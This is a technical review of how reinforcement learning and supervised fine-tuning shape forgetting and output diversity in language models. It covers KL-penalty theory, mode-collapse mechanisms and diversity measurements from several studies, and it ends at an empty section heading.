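Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount and source of the training data. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per math problem did worse than RL, whether the answers came from a larger Qwen model or from the RL-trained model, though the RL-trained model's answers worked better than the larger model's. This comparison gives RL more data, because the policy writes eight answers to each problem.

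The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT dataset in steps. SFT came close to RL when trained on about 39,000 correct answers, the number encountered during RL. It did as well as RL when trained on about 138,000 answers, the total encountered during RL, even though about 98,000 of them were wrong. The researchers suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. SFT then beat RL when trained on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL model and 10% from the larger model. Larger datasets also contained more of the rarer solution methods, which the trained models then used in other subjects.

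These results undermine the slogan as a general claim about SFT, but the best mixture still required an RL run to produce most of its data. Some of the original gap may also reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7, and the model fine-tuned on the larger model's answers 1.1. A score so far below guessing suggests that the grader often found no usable answer. MMLU-Pro accounted for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

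### Old and new modes

RL's success at preserving old behaviour is surprising because reverse KL is usually described as mode-seeking, meaning that it favours concentrating on one kind of output over covering them all. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation using bell curves. The desired distribution has an old mode centred at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode at 3.5. They train the policy until its overlap with the new mode has risen by 0.9, where 1 is complete overlap.

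If the policy is a single bell curve that starts over the old mode, it can reach the new mode only by leaving the old one. In this case, forward KL loses 0.64 of the overlap with the old mode and reverse KL loses 0.70, as the usual description predicts. The order reverses if the policy has two bell curves, one near the old mode and another at 0.5. Reverse KL moves the second curve to the new mode and barely changes the first. Forward KL moves probability away from the old mode to cover the new data, and loses 0.12 of the overlap.

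A pretrained language model has many kinds of output, so the second case seems more realistic. But the forward-KL run that forgot used a learning rate fifteen times higher than the reverse-KL run, and at the reverse-KL run's lower rate, forward KL failed to learn the new mode. Reverse KL also began to forget when the second curve had to move between 4 and 6 units, rather than the 3 in the main simulation. This suggests that RL protects old behaviour best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

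Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan quantify how SFT on new data alone removes the old kind of output. If old and new outputs never overlap, the SFT loss includes the term log[1/(1 − b)], where b is the share of the model's output that is the old kind. This term is 1.39 at b = 0.75 and reaches zero only at b = 0. If 10% of the training examples are the old kind, so is 10% of the best model's output.

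When a model is trained with reverse KL towards a target that still includes the old kind of output, training can disturb an already correct old mode only through outputs that could belong to either the old mode or the new one. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the bound on this overlap is proportional to exp(−d²/8), which falls from 0.61 at d = 2 to 0.0003 at d = 8.

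Training on small batches can still cause problems. If 1% of the policy's outputs are of the old kind, 53% of batches of 64 contain none of them. Drawing 5% of each batch from stored old examples reduces that share to 2%, and reweighting the samples keeps the target unchanged.

This theory assumes that a KL penalty makes the old behaviour part of RL's target. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their runs, so the low forgetting they found needs a further explanation, such as the bias towards nearby solutions. The theory also leaves out prompts, although in practice old and new skills are usually used on different prompts. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves analyse a reward-driven method, TTT-Discover, that can lose the old behaviour entirely if its KL penalty is too weak.

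### Close in KL but less varied

A model can stay close to its starting point and still lose variety. For a policy that always passes a yes-or-no check, the earlier identity for distance from the reference model becomes:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = −log a + KL(π ‖ filtered model)

The base model's success rate is a, so the first term is the minimum KL needed to always pass. The second is the KL added by changing the proportions among good answers. Suppose the base model passes half the time and its good answers are all equally likely. Keeping every good answer gives a KL of 0.69 nats. Keeping only half of them gives 1.39, a tenth gives 3.00, and a hundredth gives 5.30. Over a 500-token text, even 5.30 nats averages about 0.01 nats per token.

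Forward KL penalizes the complete loss of an answer more heavily than reverse KL does, but it can also stay low when a model narrows severely. Suppose the base model divides its answers equally among ten kinds, and training raises one kind from 10% to 90% while the other nine share the rest equally. The KL is 1.76 nats in both directions. In Chen and colleagues' table, the RL models moved 1.5 and 2.6 nats on instruction following, and the SFT models moved between 25 and 61. The RL figures are large enough to allow narrowing, but they don't show that it happened.

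A model can also move far from the base model without its output becoming much less varied. If the base model opens one answer in 1,000 with a certain phrase and SFT makes it open every answer that way, the reverse KL is 6.9 nats, even if everything after the phrase is as varied as before. Training texts that the base model didn't write teach it many such habits of wording and layout.

In the digit task, by contrast, SFT's extra distance came mainly from lost variety in the network's answers. One set of SFT labels gave 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. A network that starts with its answers spread evenly over the five correct digits must move at least log 5, or 1.6 nats, to match those labels. RL rewarded any correct digit, so it did not require the network to drop the other four.

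The forgetting benchmarks would miss most losses of this kind. They are mostly multiple-choice questions, instructions that a program can check, and coding problems with automatic tests, so a model that can answer each question in only one way can still get full marks.

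## Why does reward optimisation concentrate on a few outputs?

Mode collapse can come from the objective itself or from a failure to reach its optimum. The objective may score varied and narrow policies equally, or it may score a narrow policy highest. Even when the best policy is varied, the network may be unable to represent it, or training may drift towards a narrow policy. More than one of these causes can act in the same training run.

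### Without a penalty, variety earns nothing

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring text, even if its lead is small. A reward model outputs decimal numbers, so exact ties are rare. If the top review scores 0.9001, the policy never writes one that scores 0.9000, just as it never writes one that scores 0.2.

A yes-or-no reward gives every passing text the same score, so in the earlier five-output example, every policy that produces only the three good outputs has an average reward of 1. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat across these policies, so the starting point and chance determine which of them a run reaches.

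Chance alone can concentrate the policy on a few outputs. In the simplest form of RL, which doesn't subtract an average from the reward, a passing text becomes more likely each time the policy writes it, even when every text passes. The average update is then zero, but individual updates don't cancel exactly, so the policy can drift randomly towards a single answer. Subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, stops this drift once every text passes. But because the updates are then zero, they don't restore any variety already lost.

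### With a penalty, the best policy may still be narrow

A KL penalty breaks the ties, because it gives the objective a single best policy. To find out how varied that policy is, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two texts under it. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log[π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log[ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

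The first term on the right is the log ratio of the two texts' probabilities under the reference model, and the second is the reward gap divided by β. Because the left-hand side is also a logarithm, a small reward gap can produce an enormous probability ratio. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the optimal policy, the higher-reward text is 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely.

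When the reference model prefers the text with the lower reward, the two terms act in opposite directions. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two high-reward peaks has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the second has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely under the optimal policy when β is 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132. The table applies the ratio formula at other values of β.

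| β | Share of the higher-reward text, out of the two |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% |

The odds stay within 3 to 1 either way only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. Another pair of texts for the same prompt would have a different range, so no single β can balance all the good texts.

Errors in the reward model narrow the optimal policy in the same way. For example, a reward model might give normally distributed scores, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to a large set of texts that readers would rate as equally good. At β = 0.05, the average text under the optimal policy scores two standard deviations above the mean of the set, a level that only about 2% of these texts reach. At β = 0.025, it scores four standard deviations above, which about one text in 30,000 reaches. The policy then rarely produces most of the texts in the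 set, even though readers would rate them just as highly.

When β is small, reward optimisation also suppresses the minority's preference where readers really disagree. If 60% of judges prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two replies a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model assigns them equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces them in a 60:40 ratio. At β = 0.1, it produces the reply the minority prefers less than 2% of the time.

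### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's preferences

The optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between texts with equal rewards, whatever the value of β. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, but it doesn't make a rare right answer more likely relative to a common right answer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse, because they want all high-reward texts to have high probability.

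By that standard, some of the narrowness comes from pretraining or SFT, and RL just doesn't correct it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes a similar point about human preferences. If the reference model favours one of two replies by 99 to 1, the tuned model may nearly always write that reply even when people are divided. The paper calls this extreme case preference collapse. Replacing the KL penalty with any other f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL, doesn't remove the bias towards the reference model's preference.

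However, comparing the probabilities of two particular texts can exaggerate the problem. If two long replies express the same opinion, one can be 99 times as probable as the other merely because of its wording or length. A model underrepresents an opinion only if the total probability of all the texts expressing it is low.

### Non-zero probability is not variety

A KL penalty can keep every output's probability above zero and still allow mode collapse in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the reference model gives every output some probability, the best penalised policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it shows only that no output's probability falls to exactly zero. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, the second text has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so no user will ever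 see it.

Ordinary language models give every possible text some probability, with or without a penalty, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. This is true of collapsed models as well as varied ones, so it isn't evidence of variety. The lopsided model in the five-output example gives all five outputs a non-zero probability, but it writes one of them 88% of the time.

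The paper also points out that a KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, which follows from the earlier identity linking entropy and KL, but this bonus is multiplied by β. Spreading probability evenly over a million texts instead of one adds log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, of entropy. At β = 0.001, that counts for only as much as 0.014 of reward. If the million texts have the same reward and are equally likely under the reference model, one more text with the same reference probability and a reward 0.014 higher gets about as much probability as all of them together.

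### When the network can't represent the best policy

The formulas so far assume that the network can represent any distribution. If it can't, training selects among the policies the network can represent, and at small β a gain in success outweighs a large loss of variety. Dropping good answers adds KL, but each extra nat lowers the objective by only β. If the good answers are all equally likely under the base model, a gain of one percentage point in success offsets dropping 63% of them at β = 0.01, and all but one in 22,000 at β = 0.001.

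Dymetman illustrates this with two candidates from the five-output example. One succeeds 93% of the time and is nearly the filtered model, since moving 7% of its probability would make the two identical. The other is the lopsided model, which succeeds 98% of the time but would need 54% of its probability moved. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.441 and 1.223 nats. The objective prefers the lopsided model when its advantage in success exceeds the cost of its extra distance:

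0.98 − 0.93 > β · (1.223 − 0.441)

This holds when β is below 0.05 / 0.782, or about 0.064. The table gives the objective (success minus β times KL) for these two policies, the filtered model, and a model that always writes the second output.

| Policy | Success | KL | Objective at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
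| Close to filtered | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| Always the second output | 100% | 1.51 | 0.849 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The filtered model is the best of the four at every β shown. If the network can't represent it, the ranking of the other three reverses as β falls. The most varied of them is best at β = 0.1, and the model with only one output is best at β = 0.05.

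A single text is easy for a network to represent, because the network only has to learn the next token at each position. The filtered model is much harder to represent, because it may require coordinating choices many tokens apart. For example, a model often can't tell in advance which of its solutions will be correct. Suppose it uses algebra on half its attempts at a problem and geometry on the other half, and algebra succeeds 90% of the time and geometry 80%. The optimal policy at β = 0.01 would write only correct solutions, 53% of them algebraic. But if training can change only how often the model picks each method, and not how often the method works, then each method's success rate acts as its reward. The gap in reward is 0.1, and the best available policy chooses algebra over geometry by 22,000 to 1.

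Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, analyse training for reasoning in terms of strategies, which they define as groups of texts that updates make more or less likely together. In tests on mathematics problems, these groups broadly matched recognisable solution methods. Assuming that each strategy has a fixed reward, they prove that no fixed penalty based on KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, always prevents concentration. Once the reward gap between the best two strategies is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability goes to the best one. The assumption matters because, in the algebra example, a model that learned to avoid wrong solutions within each method would keep both methods.

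### A small experiment with two causes

Dymetman also trained a tiny model on the three-token task described earlier, in which a text passes if its first and last tokens match. Each token has three possible values, so there are 27 possible texts, and nine of them pass. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. Dymetman calculated the updates exactly over all 27 texts instead of sampling, so they contained no random noise.

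| β | Entropy (nats) | Share of the most common text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, 97% of the trained model's outputs were one of the three texts that repeat a single token throughout. At smaller β, it wrote only one of them.

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the model's inability to represent the filtered model. This explains the fall from nine texts to three, but not the fall from three to one. To pass every time, the model must allow only one first token for each middle token, so it can write at most three passing texts. A policy that repeats its first token, and picks that token in the base model's proportions, also passes every time. It is closer to the base model than a policy with one text, so it has a higher objective at every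 β, but training did not reach it.

In a further test in the same paper, the last token could depend on both earlier ones, so the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman concludes that the path training takes matters, because the strong early pull towards success leads the policy to a single text before it can get near the filtered model.

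### Early leads grow during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can amplify a small lead. They consider a policy with one adjustable score for each possible answer, known as a logit, which determines the answer's probability. Training makes very small steps along the exact gradient of the average reward. If two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and advantages a₁ and a₂, then

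rate of change of log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

The policy samples common answers more often, so they receive more updates. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 48% and 32%, and a wrong answer has the other 20%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. The logit of the first correct answer then rises at a rate of 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096, and that of the second at 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064. The first answer's lead over the second therefore grows, although both earn the same reward.

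How concentrated the outputs become depends on how much the model has to learn. The table shows the solutions to these equations for two correct answers and one wrong one. In every row, the leading answer starts with 60% of the total probability of the correct answers, the same share the filtered model would give it.

| Success rate at the start | Leader's share at 95% success | Leader's share at 99% success |
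|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 75% |
| 10% | 86% | 92% |
| 1% | 95% | 97% |

A model that starts with a low success rate needs many updates, and most of them reinforce its most likely answer. It therefore loses much more variety in reaching a given success rate than a model that already succeeds most of the time.

These figures support the mechanism but not the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. As the wrong answer disappears, the advantages of the two good answers shrink towards zero, and the lead of one over the other grows more and more slowly. If every answer had the same reward to begin with, the probabilities would not change. The result also depends on the update rule. If training changed each logit by the answer's advantage alone, without weighting it by the answer's probability, two equally good answers would keep their original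 odds relative to each other.

The paper's clearest experiment uses a grid with two goals of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both goals early in training, but the policy later reached the 35-path goal nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. A policy that took all 42 paths equally often would reach that goal 83% of the time. A similar effect is plausible in writing, where a common idea can be phrased in many ways and an unusual one in few.

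Sinha and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO and a KL penalty on puzzles with several valid answers. Repeated sampling from the trained model found 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 10% of the valid logical expressions. The results table omits the model before training, so these figures don't show how much RL narrowed the range of its outputs.

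### A good answer can crowd out a better one

Weighting updates by probability can even make the best answer less likely. Suppose a policy writes a good answer 60% of the time, the best answer 5% of the time and a bad one 35% of the time, with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.59, so the best answer has the largest advantage, 0.41, against 0.31 for the good one. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives logit updates of 0.021 for the best answer and 0.186 for the good one. An answer becomes more likely only if its update exceeds the probability-weighted average update. That average is 0.040 here, so the best answer becomes less likely even though the average reward rises.

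Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this effect can be extreme. In the cases they construct, the base model writes a best answer at least one time in six. Training uses exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer, so neither noise nor the network's limits can cause the effect. The average reward rises throughout, but the best answer's probability first falls to about exp(−c/√ε), where ε is the permitted shortfall from the highest reward and c is a constant. Training eventually recovers, but the number of steps this takes grows exponentially as ε shrinks. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't establish how often real runs come close to it.

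The same theorem covers training with a KL penalty. Training can finish close to the highest reward only if the penalty coefficient β is small, and a small penalty does little to restore an answer that has become rare. Suppose the reference model writes an answer 40% of the time and the policy now writes it 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.01, the penalty raises this answer's effective reward by 0.01 · log 400, or about 0.06. The update multiplies this by the answer's probability, which leaves about 0.00006. Restoring the answer would still improve the objective, but an ordinary training run may end long before that happens.

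### Is reverse KL to blame, or the target?

A common explanation of mode collapse is that RL minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target distribution, such as the single bell curve described earlier. When they gave the model a separate probability for each outcome, minimising KL in either direction recovered both peaks of a two-peaked target. On this view, the target causes the collapse, and a better optimiser would only reach a narrow target more reliably.

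They also warn against expecting variety from a forward KL penalty. Subtracting this penalty from the reward differs from SFT, which minimises forward KL directly, and it has a target of its own:

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is slightly higher than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Texts with equal rewards again keep their odds from the reference model. When rewards differ, the target can still be narrow, but much less so than under reverse KL. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-reward text are 2.4 to 1 at β = 0.1, 20 to 1 at 0.01 and 200 to 1 at 0.001. Under reverse KL, they rise from 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 to 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 at 0.001. The 2025 version of the paper says that variety depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL, which understates this difference.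 The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists the type of penalty among the things that determine the target.

Dymetman blames reverse KL, arguing that real networks can't match the target exactly. The three-token experiment partly supports him. Minimising forward KL from the filtered model produced a policy that kept far more of the good texts, but it passed only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%. When a policy can't match the target, the direction of the KL determines whether it loses variety or has a lower pass rate. In this experiment, forward KL lost nearly all the improvement in pass rate that RL was meant to add.

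The main language-model test of GX-Chen and colleagues' theory fits their explanation less well than they suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. At several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer. Most of these runs ended with 1, which the base model already produced more often. But the two answers had equal rewards, so the optimal policy would have kept the base model's proportions between them. That policy would produce nearly all 1s only if the base model's valid answers were already nearly all 1s, and it would never produce mostly 2s, yet the remaining collapsed runs did. Something in the training must therefore have narrowed the outputs further.

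*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to divide the responsibility. It measures concentration by the probability that two independent samples are identical, then splits the excess over a desired distribution into two parts:

excess = (trained policy − optimal policy) + (optimal policy − desired distribution)

Each term is the probability of a match under that distribution. The first part covers errors in training and the limits of the network, and the second comes from the objective. Suppose 80% of the base model's valid answers had been 1. The match probability is 0.5 for an even split, 0.68 for the optimal policy, and 1 for a policy that always writes 1. The objective would then account for 0.18 of the 0.5 excess, and training errors and network limits for the other 0.32.

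How much of the narrowing comes from the objective itself depends on the type of reward. With a learned reward model and a small KL penalty weight β, reward differences too small for any reader to notice can by themselves make the optimal policy narrow. With a yes-or-no reward, the optimal policy keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so any narrowing among those answers must come from the network or the training. Developers can check for this by sampling the base model, discarding the incorrect answers, and comparing how often each kind of answer appears in the remaining samples and in the RL model's output.

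## How much variety do the two kinds of model lose in practice?

Either RL or SFT can lose more variety, depending on what the SFT model learned from, how long it trained, and what the researchers counted as variety. In the best-known comparison, from 2023, a summarising model trained with RL gave almost the same summary each time it saw the same post, while the SFT model gave many different ones. In two studies from 2026, SFT reduced variety more than RL did.

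### What "narrow" can mean

A model whose texts occupy a "narrow output subspace" may have any of several properties, and each has its own measures:

- Few distinct texts. Two samples for the same prompt are often identical, so the collision probability is high.
- Low entropy. Most of the probability falls on a few texts, or on a few final answers.
- Similar wording. The texts share many word sequences. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between each text and the others. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different sequences of one to five tokens and divides by the number expected from equally many random draws. This corrects for length, which distorted the simpler diversity scores discussed earlier.
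- Similar meaning. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of each pair of texts.
- Few strategies. All the solutions to a problem use algebra, for example, or all the programs have the same structure.

A model's outputs can vary in wording but little in meaning, as when sixteen film reviews all praise the acting in different words. Long texts are hardly ever identical, so the collision probability (the chance that two samples are the same) can be near zero even when every sample makes the same point.

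The Vendi score uses similarity of meaning to calculate the effective number of different texts in a set. It scales the table of similarities between all pairs so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, then takes the exponential of their entropy. For two texts, the score is 2 if their similarity is 0, 1.38 if it is 0.8, and 1 if they are the same.

These measures don't describe the model's weights, and a developer who trains only a small set of weights can get either a varied model or a narrow one. In the 2023 summarisation study, the experimenters froze the first 80% of the layers for both SFT and RL, and the two models still differed greatly in variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and some models became more varied while others became less so.

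### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Experimenters sample several texts per prompt, score each set for variety, and average the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they take one text per prompt and score the whole collection as a single set. A model that always writes the same summary of a given post, but a different one for each post, has no variety within a prompt and plenty across prompts. A model that writes nearly the same summary for every post has little of either.

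For tasks with a correctness check, researchers also report pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of k samples passes. If a model passes on a particular prompt with probability p, its chance there is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Pass@16 is over 99.99% for the first and still 50% for the second.

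In practice p is unknown. If c of n samples passed, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the chance that k samples drawn at random from those n, without replacement, all failed. With 4 passes out of 16, this gives a pass@4 of 73%, while using 4/16 as p in the formula above gives 68%.

Variety raises pass@k only where the model would otherwise fail. A model that gives the same correct solution every time has a perfect pass@k at every k.

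### Summaries in 2023

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using SFT on about 120,000 posts with reference summaries. Starting from the SFT model, they then ran PPO with β at 0.05 and a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They also used that reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model.

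GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the reference summaries. Best-of-16 beat the references most often, followed by RL and then SFT. The order was the same for Reddit posts and for news articles, a type of text not in the training data.

To measure variety, the experimenters drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. RL summaries of the same post varied far less in wording and meaning than SFT summaries. A third measure showed no meaningful difference. It used a classifier to label whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and scored a set as more varied if it had more contradictions.

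The exact figures come from a parallel experiment with OPT, another family of base models, in which best-of-n chose from 64 summaries. The table covers the smallest and largest of five model sizes.

| Measure | 125M: SFT | RL | Best-of-n | 6.7B: SFT | RL | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, within a prompt | 0.81 | 0.15 | – | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Meaning, within a prompt | 0.50 | 0.15 | – | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
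| Contradiction, within a prompt | 0.26 | −1.08 | – | 0.06 | −1.54 | – |
| Wording, across prompts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Contradiction, across prompts | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The largest RL model's wording score was 0.07. Sixteen copies of one summary would get the lowest possible score, about 0.06 (1/16), so this model wrote practically the same summary every time. The contradiction measure also fell on OPT, but not on LLaMA.

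The loss of variety across prompts is much less certain. Kirk and colleagues found that the LLaMA model's summaries of different posts were slightly more alike after RL, and they regard this as the first rigorous evidence that RL makes a model produce similar text whatever the prompt. The smallest OPT model shows the same effect, but the 6.7-billion-parameter one does not. After RL, that larger model produced almost the same summary each time for a given post, yet its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

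They also tested models trained to follow instructions and saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RL. They suspect this is because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence, and these answers were much longer, especially after RL. The SFT data may also have contributed, because a single OpenAI model had written all the reference answers. RL produced better answers than both best-of-16 and SFT in this setting, and its quality held up much better than SFT's on unfamiliar instructions with several steps.

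### Is the reward or the training method responsible?

Best-of-n uses the same SFT model and reward model as RL, but no RL training. If the reward alone were making summaries alike, best-of-n summaries should also be less varied. Across prompts, the LLaMA model's best-of-16 summaries were at least about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT samples, while the RL model's were less varied. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model can't fully explain the drop in variety.

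This evidence applies only to the small loss of variety across prompts. Best-of-n wasn't measured within a prompt, where RL lost the most variety. The largest OPT model had no loss across prompts to explain.

Best-of-16 also applies the reward less strongly than RL can. It makes any one summary at most 16 times as likely, so a summary that the SFT model writes once in 1,000 attempts can appear at most 16 times in 1,000, while RL has no such limit. The comparison therefore shows only that moderate selection with this reward doesn't make summaries of different posts more alike. Stronger optimisation of the same reward might still narrow the output, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts when β is small.

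Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA models with KL penalty coefficients (β) between 0.01 and 1. A larger β brings the optimal policy closer to the SFT model, whose outputs were varied, so raising β should have increased variety within a prompt. Instead, variety fell and the summaries generally got worse. The objective doesn't explain this result, which suggests that the training process caused it. These runs probably ended far from the optimal policy.

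### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Kirk and colleagues compared RL with the SFT model it started from, so their figures don't show what SFT itself had removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured each stage against the base model. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training, along three routes:

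- Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then RL with a correctness check and no KL penalty.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT model, went through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, and then had its own DPO and RL stages.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL, in six versions.

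Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and removed the reasoning before comparing answers. The table shows the change in how much answers to the same prompt vary in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
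| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On the Think route, SFT accounted for all of the net loss of variety. On the Instruct route, the second round of SFT used a wider range of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, so the data seem to matter more than the method. But the two routes differ in more than their data, since Instruct had two rounds of SFT. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, variety didn't recover, so the reasoning format wasn't suppressing it.

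RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because these models had changed little on several of the tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly and the RL-Zero models between 49% and 61%, while Think reached 93%. RL-Zero's stories beat the base model's in only about half of the comparisons. RL could also remove a lot of variety after SFT. On GSM8K, the RL stage of the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's variety.

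Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers and was worth losing. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. Pass@k reveals little about variety among correct answers. On GSM8K, all the models had a pass@16 of 94% to 97%, although the Vendi score of the final Think model's 16 answers was only about 1.3.

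Whether training appears to increase or reduce variety can depend on the measure. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low wording score may partly reflect repetitive text, because the experimenters sampled every model at temperature 0.6, below the 1.0 the developers recommend for the base model.

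### One solution per problem

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, compared SFT with GRPO using a small Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems. SFT used one reference solution per problem. Answer entropy in the table is the entropy of the final answers across repeated samples.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Majority vote correct | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 2.45 |
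| SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 0.85 |
| RL | 63.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 1.35 |

SFT and RL had nearly the same pass@1, but SFT reduced answer entropy more and gained much less at pass@100. Khan and colleagues attribute this to SFT's use of a single reference solution, because continued training shifts probability to that solution from other valid ones.

The length of training probably also mattered. In an SFT run they recorded on MATH, the loss on held-out solutions was lowest after 1,000 steps, when accuracy was 56.5%. By 5,000 steps the training loss had fallen to 0.04, so the model had nearly memorised the training solutions, and the held-out loss had more than doubled. Accuracy had risen to 62.4%, the same as that of the narrow SFT model in the table, which therefore appears to be heavily overtrained.

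Answer entropy is also an odd measure of variety here, because each problem has only one correct answer. A model that always answered correctly would have zero entropy, even if it used many different solutions to each problem. Since SFT and RL were right about equally often, the difference in their entropy reflects how their wrong answers were spread and which problems they got right.

The table also contains an inconsistency. A majority vote can be correct only if at least one sample is correct, so majority-vote accuracy can't exceed pass@100 on the same samples. In the table, it is higher by 2.0 points for SFT and 1.3 points for RL. Either the columns come from different samples or some figures are wrong, so the size of RL's advantage is uncertain.

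*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) provides some supporting evidence from the wording of model outputs. The paper compares SFT on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using the ordinary loss and using the same loss with an added term that discourages overconfidence. Solutions to competition problems were more repetitive with the ordinary loss, with a Self-BLEU of 43.1 versus 35.6 with the added term. The comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT removed because it lacks a figure for the model before SFT.

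### Too uniform or too varied

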